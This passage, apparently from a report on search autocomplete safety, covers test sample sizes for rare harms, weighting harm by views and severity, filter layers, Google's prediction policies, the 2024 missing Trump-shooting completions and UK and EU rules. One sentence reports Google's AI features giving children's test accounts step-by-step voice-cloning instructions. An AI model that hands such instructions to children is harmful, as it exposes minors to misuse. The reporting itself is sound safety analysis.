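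The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Meta's AI assistant recognised a misspelled search about self-harm while the search results on the same screen recommended harmful accounts. Common Sense Media thinks Google could extend AI Mode's protections to AI Overviews. Separate teams could explain both cases, but so could cost or speed. A large model is too slow to check each completion as the user types, but it could check stored lists of completions overnight.

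### How large a test would have to be

Rare harms are hard to find in a small test. Suppose a company displays 5 billion suggestions a day and one in a million is harmful. (Both numbers are invented, but Common Sense Media gives an estimate of 14 billion Google searches a day, and the search box can update its completions several times during each one.) The company would display 5,000 harmful suggestions a day, but a test of 10,000 random suggestions would have only about a 1% chance of including one.

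We can also work out what a clean test rules out. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the probability that *n* random suggestions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the company needs this probability to be 5% or less, which gives

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

For a rate of one in a million, *n* is about 3 million. The table applies the same rule to smaller tests.

| Random suggestions tested, all harmless | Highest rate of harm still plausible | Harmful displays a day at that rate |
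|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 15 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5,000 |

A system can therefore get a perfect score on 10,000 suggestions and still show harmful suggestions 1.5 million times a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

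Judging three million suggestions is feasible. At five seconds each, the work would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years for one full-time employee, which a big search company could easily pay for. Software could do much of it more cheaply, but if the classifier missed half of the harmful suggestions, the test would need twice as many samples to support the same conclusion.

Recognising the harm is harder. Nobody can find out in five seconds whether a plumber committed fraud, so when judges find no harm, that only rules out the kinds they could see.

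Chat testers avoid huge samples by choosing prompts that are likely to expose failures. Common Sense Media used 214 prompts that clearly called for a referral, which was more than enough to distinguish a 58% success rate from its 95% target. Suggestion testers can do the same. Suppose all 5,000 harmful displays in the example come from the riskiest 0.1% of displays, such as those that follow a person's name. One in a thousand of those displays would then be harmful, and finding no harm in a sample of about 3,000 of them would be enough to rule out a rate that high. But a company has to know which displays are riskiest, and this sample would miss any harm that follows ordinary prefixes.

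Even a high success rate can leave many failures on a large service. Common Sense Media estimates that about 38,000 of Google's users in the United States die by suicide each year. If each made one search that revealed the crisis, a system that recognised 95% of those searches would still miss about 1,900. We don't know how many people make such a search, so this figure illustrates scale and is not a count of preventable deaths.

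### When chat deserves more testing

A suggestion system can have protections even if no tests of it have been published, and some kinds of suggestion have had years of safety work. Google began removing offensive completions in 2016, and by 2023 it offered none for "why are gay people so". In that case it was stricter with completions than with search results, since anyone could still type a hostile question in full and get links.

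A short suggestion also can't do everything that a long answer can. Using accounts that posed as children's, Common Sense Media got Google's AI features to give step-by-step instructions for cloning a voice. A search completion is too short to contain instructions. At worst, it can lead someone to a page that has them, and that page may have its own safeguards.

Even a one-word suggestion can be defamatory, though. Brevity can also make a false statement more likely, as when Apple's summary of news about an arrest warrant reported an arrest.

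A rough comparison can help a company divide its testing budget. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 million answers a day and, like the suggestions, does harm one time in a million. It would give 500 harmful answers a day, against 5,000 harmful suggestions. Chat and suggestions would do equal harm in total if the average harmful answer were ten times as bad as the average harmful suggestion. If it were a hundred times as bad, which is plausible when the answers include dangerous medical advice, chat should get most of the budget. Suggestions would still account for about 9% of the harm, which is too much to ignore.

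### What a better test would measure

A suitable test would weight each harmful suggestion by how often people see it. Google made a related point when it rejected Common Sense Media's findings, calling the test queries "ambiguous and contrived" and unlike the way people really use Search (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe for kids*). Google also said it couldn't reproduce many of the answers, but that is weak evidence against the findings because the answers change from one search to the next.

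Google is right that a failure on a query nobody types does little harm. But if the company published how often people see each kind of harmful output, it could show whether the testers exaggerated the problem.

Display-weighted harm also needs a judgment about severity. For each suggestion, the tester multiplies the number of displays by a severity score and then adds up the results:

*H* = *d*₁*s*₁ + *d*₂*s*₂ + … ,

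where *d* is the number of times people see a harmful suggestion and *s* is how bad one display is. The figures below are invented.

| Harmful suggestion | Displays a day | Severity | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mild stereotype after a common prefix | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| A self-harm tutorial, suggested to teenagers | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| "Fraud" after the honest plumber's name | 13 | 1,000 | 13,000 |

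The stereotype would be the most urgent problem if we counted only displays, but the tutorial comes first when we also weight by severity. People will disagree about the severity scores, so a company should publish them separately from the display counts.

The plumber ranks last either way, even though the completion could ruin his business. It is shown 400 times a month, about one in every 375 million of the company's displays, so even a random sample of 3 million suggestions would almost certainly miss it. A second measure should therefore cover the worst case for a named person. Testers would draw names at random, including rare ones, and record the worst completion for each name and the share of people searching for that name who see it. For the plumber, that share could be close to 100%.

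The sample-size rule works for names too. If 3,000 random names produce no false accusations, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one name in a thousand would produce one. In a country of 50 million people, up to 50,000 could still be falsely accused, so a company would want to test many more names.

Testing with invented names would avoid some of the fact-checking. If a language model suggests "fraud" after the name of a person who doesn't exist, the accusation has no basis. For a system that relies on search logs, the company could add a few fake searches pairing an invented plumber's name with "fraud" to a private copy of the log. It could then measure how many searches it takes for the accusation to appear, and how long the completion stays after the searches stop.

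The third measure is wrongful suppression, or how often the system withholds something harmless. Without it, a search box that never suggests anything would get a perfect safety score. Anthropic and OpenAI already measure needless refusals in chat. The measure matters even more for suggestions, because users can see when a chatbot refuses but will rarely notice a missing completion.

The tester should report this rate for each group as well as overall. Suppose 1% of harmless completions mention gay people, and a filter withholds 60% of those but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be only about 1.6%, and a company that looked only at this figure wouldn't notice that it was withholding most of the harmless completions that mention gay people.

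## How are suggestions filtered and regulated, and does it work?

According to 9to5Google, Google gives three reasons why its search box may show no completions: its software detected something that might break the rules, someone reported the prediction and Google agreed with the report, or too few people search for the term. Users can't tell from the empty list which reason applies.

### Six layers of filtering

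A company can stop a harmful completion at six stages, roughly in this order.

| Layer | What it withholds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked words | Any completion that contains a listed word | Misses accusations in ordinary words |
| Blocked prefixes | Every completion after certain openings | Also hides harmless questions |
| Classifiers | Completions that software scores as harmful | Can't tell a false accusation from a true one |
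| Human review | Completions that an employee judges to break the rules | Covers only what someone looks at |
| User reports | Completions that someone complained about | The harm has already begun |
| Legal removal | Completions that a lawyer or court challenges | Costs money and takes time |

Google says its automated systems look for predictions that are violent, hateful or disparaging, and also for ones that lead to such content. A prediction can therefore disappear because of the web pages it leads to, even if its own words are harmless. If the software misses a bad prediction, employees can remove it along with close variations, so removing "fraud" should also remove "frauds".

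Layers of filtering tend to miss the same harmful completions, so having several protects people less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, if three layers each missed one harmful completion in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. "Rats" after the bakery's name could get past every layer, so the bakery may depend on somebody reporting it.

Google added some of these protections only after complaints. By June 2016 it was filtering offensive completions of people's names because, Google (2016) said, users had found too many hurtful predictions about people. In February 2017 it was testing a link for reporting offensive predictions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Method To Report Autocomplete Suggestions* (2017). A year later it widened its ban on hateful predictions to cover prejudice against any individual or group, not only groups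 defined by characteristics such as race or religion. Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* mentions an exception for sensitive song lyrics and book titles if the completion makes the source clear.

### What Google bans

Google's current policies forbid predictions that are dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit, terrorist, violent or vulgar. Four more rules apply only to completions:

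- A prediction can't take a position for or against a politician or party, or make a claim about how people can vote or whether an election is honest.
- It can't make a health claim that could be medically hazardous.
- It can't link a named individual with terms that may be disparaging or sensitive.
- It can't accuse individuals or groups of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established or expert evidence.

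The rule about named individuals does not depend on whether a prediction is true. This makes it easier to apply, because Google can withhold "fraud" after the plumber's name without finding out whether he cheated anyone. The rule about malevolent acts depends on evidence. Google also allows exceptions to all these rules, for example when a prediction helps people understand current events.

The table applies these rules to some of the examples used so far. Google hasn't ruled on any of them.

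| Completion | Relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "fraud" after the honest plumber's name | Named individuals | Withheld |
| "embezzlement" after the convicted embezzler's name | Named individuals, with a possible exception for current events | Unclear |
| "cures cancer" after "garlic" | Hazardous health claims | Withheld |
| "rats" after the bakery's name | Unreliable content, if Google treats it as a rumour | Unclear |
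| "lawsuit" after a solar company's name | None that clearly applies | Displayed |

Businesses get less protection than people, which is defensible because customers have a stronger claim to know about a company's record than about a stranger's private life. But a sole trader could lose just as much business from a false rumour whether he works under his own name or as "Quick Fix Plumbing", and the rule clearly covers him only in the first case.

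Google applies stricter rules to completions than to ordinary search results. Its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) explains that users may find completions and similar features more credible because of how Google presents them. On its help page, Google says that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions" but accepts that people might take them that way. The German court took a similar view of how users read completions, although Google drew a different legal conclusion in its defense.

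### How filters hide legitimate questions

Harmless completions greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate filter can withhold mostly harmless material. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate completions is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million candidates, it would withhold 950 harmful completions and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of what it withheld would be harmless.

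The company could adjust the classifier to flag fewer completions. If it flagged only 0.1% of harmless completions but caught 70% of harmful ones, it would withhold 999 harmless completions and 700 harmful ones. Users could then see 300 harmful completions instead of 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the extra 250 are.

Google publishes accuracy figures for a similar filter on Discover, its personalised feed of articles. Between 73% and 90% of the items it filtered out as racy, commercial, violent or profane did break the rules. These figures may not apply to completions, which are much shorter and give software less context. They also don't show how much harmful material the filter missed.

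Wrongly withholding a completion usually does little harm because, as Google points out, people can still type the whole query and get results. It does more harm when the user doesn't know the right words or the question is urgent. A rule against claims about voting could block the false completion "vote by text message" but also "polling station closed early", which may be true.

A blank list can also look like a judgment about the subject. If "protestants are" brings up ten completions and "catholics are" brings up none, users may conclude that the search engine favours Catholics, or that people say terrible things about them. The search engine could show a short notice saying that it withholds completions on certain topics. This might work for a broad topic such as political violence, but a notice beside the plumber's name would make customers think there was something to hide.

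### The missing completions about Donald Trump

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then running for president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. About two weeks later, people noticed that Google wasn't suggesting searches about the shooting. AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) describes screenshots in which "attempted assassination of tr" brought up the attempts on Harry Truman and Gerald Ford but not the one on Trump. Typing "president donald" brought up only "president donald duck" and "president donald regan".

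Posts that called this election interference received more than a million likes and shares. According to Cercone and Swann (2024), who checked the claims for PolitiFact, Elon Musk accused Google of having "a search ban" on Trump, and Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google".

Google explained the two gaps separately. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, wrote to Senator Roger Marshall that the company's systems block predictions about hypothetical political violence against current figures. The block didn't apply to Truman because he is a historical figure. An assassination attempt on Trump was hypothetical until the shooting on 13 July, but the systems were out of date and continued to block completions about it afterwards.

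Isakowitz wrote that the problem with "president donald" was a bug that affected past presidents from both parties. Typing "president ba" brought up "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama, and "vice president k" brought up nothing, although Kamala Harris was vice president and Trump's opponent. This is good evidence against bias in that case, because someone trying to help Harris would be unlikely to have hidden her too.

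The evidence about the assassination attempt is weaker. A general block on violence against current politicians would hide completions about Trump and leave those about Truman, but so would a deliberate decision to hide the attack on Trump. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to check whether Google had also withheld completions about real attacks on other living politicians. Marshall (2024) asked for other cases in which Google had taken the same precautions. Isakowitz named none in his reply, and he didn't provide the internal correspondence that Marshall had requested.

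Marshall's other arguments are less convincing. He thought that if completions reflected recent searches, the huge interest in the shooting should have put it on the list, but a filter removes candidates however popular they are. He also asked why Google offered completions for "political violence" if it had protections against that subject. A block on imagined attacks against current politicians wouldn't need to cover the general phrase.

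Two search researchers told AP that they saw nothing suspicious. Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University suggested that the search engine might average its counts over a long period, so recent searches weren't yet frequent enough to be suggested. This could happen in some systems, but Google gives extra weight to trending queries and blamed its filter instead. Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University found Google's explanation plausible and said that claims of targeted political action are hard to prove because there are many other possible causes.

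The completions also came back unevenly, which looks more like a software update than the end of a ban. By Tuesday 30 July, AP found Trump's name among the completions for "attempted assassination of", but it disappeared when the user added "tr". PolitiFact's staff got "Donald Trump" as the first completion for "president donald" in the Google app, while other people were getting "Donald Duck". Anyone who typed a full query about the shooting got plenty of results, so hiding the completions would have done little to hide the news.

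Even if Google had no political motive, it left a block in place during an election campaign after one of the most widely reported events of the year. It began making improvements on 29 July, 16 days after the shooting but only about a day after the complaints spread. Google apparently could have acted much sooner if someone had checked, after the attack, its rules on political violence.

Senator Marshall did not accept the explanation. In his office's *Senator Marshall Calls For Google CEO to Testify Before Congress*, he objected that Google had treated the attempt as "hypothetical" for days after Trump was nearly killed. The House Oversight Committee announced a separate investigation on 14 August in *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024).

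Marshall also threatened Google's Section 230 protection because Google had withheld a completion, while Obado and others wanted courts to set that protection aside because Google had displayed one. A search company that tries to satisfy one kind of critic can therefore strengthen the other's case.

### What users want from moderation

The 20 people Jhaver interviewed broadly agreed that search engines should remove plainly inappropriate completions, such as ones that lead to illegal content. Many also wanted fake news and stereotypes removed, on grounds of truth and decency. They saw a conflict between good information and access to different views, but found it hard to say how a search engine should resolve it.

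The interviewees mostly held the search companies responsible for deciding what to filter, and expected more moderation from them than from social media. They also thought that lawmakers, website owners and users should play a part. Sharing responsibility is sensible in cases like the Trump dispute, where people who distrust Google won't accept its word that a block was neutral. But the interviewees didn't settle who should make the final decision when these groups disagree.

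All of them said that the tools for reporting a completion were too hard to find. They wanted to know what happened to their reports and why, and to see the sources behind each suggestion. However, a completion based on search logs may come from thousands of private searches, so a search engine could give a count or a date but not a document to check.

The interviewees often asked for personal controls too, such as a way to mute certain words. These would help when a completion hurts the person who sees it. For example, someone who has lost a child could mute words that remind them of the death. They wouldn't help the plumber, because the word "fraud" appears on his customers' screens, and his customers have no reason to mute it.

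Twenty interviews can show what people care about, but not how many people agree or how many would open a settings menu to mute a word.

### Britain's rules for search suggestions

Britain has rules specifically for search completions. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom publishes codes that describe how online services can meet their legal duties. A service that follows a code counts as complying. It can use another method, but it must keep a record of how that method meets the duty.

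Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), a June draft that includes amendments not then in force, covers "predictive search suggestions" on general search engines with more than 7 million monthly UK users. These search engines should give users an easy way to report a suggestion that seems to lead to "priority illegal content", which includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. They should then consider whether the wording creates a clear and material risk that users will encounter illegal content. If it does, they should stop recommending the suggestion to anyone in the UK.

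This test depends on where a suggestion leads, not on what it implies about someone. The name of a website that sells stolen card details could qualify. "Fraud" after the plumber's name would not, because it doesn't lead to illegal content, and defamation in Britain is a matter for a private lawsuit. Most of the stereotypes that auditors have found would not qualify either.

The measure takes effect only when somebody complains. The Online Safety Act Network criticised Ofcom's earlier draft codes for focusing on dealing with illegal content after someone had identified it. The same criticism applies here, because Ofcom sets no deadline in this measure for dealing with a report and doesn't ask search engines to test their suggestions beforehand. Yet in the same code it asks them to detect searches about suicide and show a helpline. Software that can recognise a search for suicide methods could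 also check for such searches among the suggestions before they appear.

Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services* adds a similar measure for suggestions that lead to material harmful to children, such as pornography or the promotion of eating disorders. The code came into force on 25 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued Protection of Children Code of Practice*. Search engines that pose several risks to children should also explain how to report a suggestion. The explanation should include pictures, video or interactive material for children and a separate section for parents.

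The children's measure could also affect adults. When a search engine removes a suggestion under this measure, it should do so for every UK user of any part of the service that children can normally access. If the search engine doesn't check ages, that includes all its UK users.

Both measures apply only to services that search the wider internet. TikTok and Instagram search their own users' posts, so the suggestions that testers found on child accounts fall outside these measures. Ofcom has separate codes for social media.

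### Risk assessments in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has no specific rule for completions. Article 34 requires very large search engines to assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, operation or use of their services. These include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

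Google's risk assessment, published in December 2025, covers the year to June 2025. For each of 39 possible harms from Search, Google estimated how severe and likely the harm would be without protections. It then reviewed its protections and estimated the remaining risk. For example, it concluded that some risk of misleading information about businesses remains, because pages containing it still appear when users look for them.

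Google mentions Autocomplete in this assessment mainly to explain its stricter policies. Its figures for removals from Search cover web addresses, including more than 1.7 billion removed for infringing intellectual property, and items filtered from Discover, but not completions. Google says it bans hazardous health predictions, but doesn't say how many it caught, how many were shown to users before being caught, or how many harmless ones it withheld by mistake.

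The assessment's method also makes completions easy to overlook. Google could judge the overall risk of harassment on Search to be low because ordinary results rarely cause it, even if the completions for a few thousand private individuals were terrible.

Bing has had the same duties since August 2023, four months after the European Commission designated it as a very large search engine. Microsoft's *EU Regulation 2021/784 Terrorist Content Regulation (TCR) Transparency Report* also lists independent audits of how Bing meets them. In 2024 the Commission, which enforces the Act for the largest services, demanded internal documents about Bing, but EUbusiness reports that the Commission was concerned about generative AI features, including false answers and deepfakes. Neither the British nor the European law seems to have led to a public enforcement case about completions.

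### Does filtering work?

The best evidence that filtering works comes from Rogers, who repeated old Google searches and found fewer insults about religion, ethnicity and sexuality. But this doesn't show how well Google handles new complaints.

Google can remove a completion quickly when a lawyer asks. LHR's *Google deletes terms from the autocomplete function* (2013) reports that the firm sent Google several complaints soon after the German judgment of May 2013, and that Google deleted all but one of the terms within a week. At 400 views a month, about 90 more people would see "fraud" after the plumber's name during a week's delay.

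Google refused to delete the last term because search results contained the same combination of words. LHR replied that those pages mentioned the supposed connection only to deny it. Google had given in by 13 June. Any check that only looks for two words on the same page would wrongly count an article headed "Local plumber cleared of fraud" as support for the accusation.

These removals are weak evidence of how Google treats ordinary users, because they happened 13 years ago, right after a famous judgment, and the account comes from a firm that was advertising its success. Someone who uses the reporting link today may wait longer or get no answer. Microsoft also said it had acted on the completions that Kayser-Bril sent it in 2020, but he was a journalist about to publish them.

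Kayser-Bril's results show that ten years of individual complaints and lawsuits hadn't solved the problem. He tested queries about seven people and five groups in three languages. Across the four search engines, he found almost one slanderous or demeaning completion per query and one false statement for every two queries. His definition included calling someone ugly, and Yahoo did much worse than the others, so these figures don't measure serious defamation on Google. Google's reporting form didn't cover suggestions in Google Translate.

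Much less is known about how often removed completions come back. One entrepreneur's completions reappeared when users typed one more letter, and TikTok was again showing children sexualised suggestions a few months after the company said it had acted, but neither case gives a rate. Researchers could measure it by collecting a few hundred completions that companies say they have removed, then checking each one daily for a year with small changes to the prefix.

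There is also little evidence on how filtering varies between languages. Rogers found weaker filtering in southern European and Balkan languages, and Google's list of risks includes algorithms that are "less well trained in some languages, dialects, and vernaculars". But Google doesn't publish its completion filter's error rates by language. This matters most for languages with few speakers, because a phrase that only a few thousand people would recognise as an insult attracts few reports, and the company may have no employee who understands it.

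There is even less evidence about the new laws. Ofcom's children's measure has applied for little more than a year, and there seem to be no public figures on how many suggestions people have reported under either British code or what the search engines did with them.

Google can measure this kind of effect. When a search clearly relates to child sexual abuse material, Google warns the user that such material is illegal. By its own evaluation, the warning increased searches in which users clicked nothing by 20% to 27% and reduced further searches for such material by 15%. Google could use the same method to test whether removing a completion that suggests an accusation reduces searches for that accusation, or whether people type it anyway.
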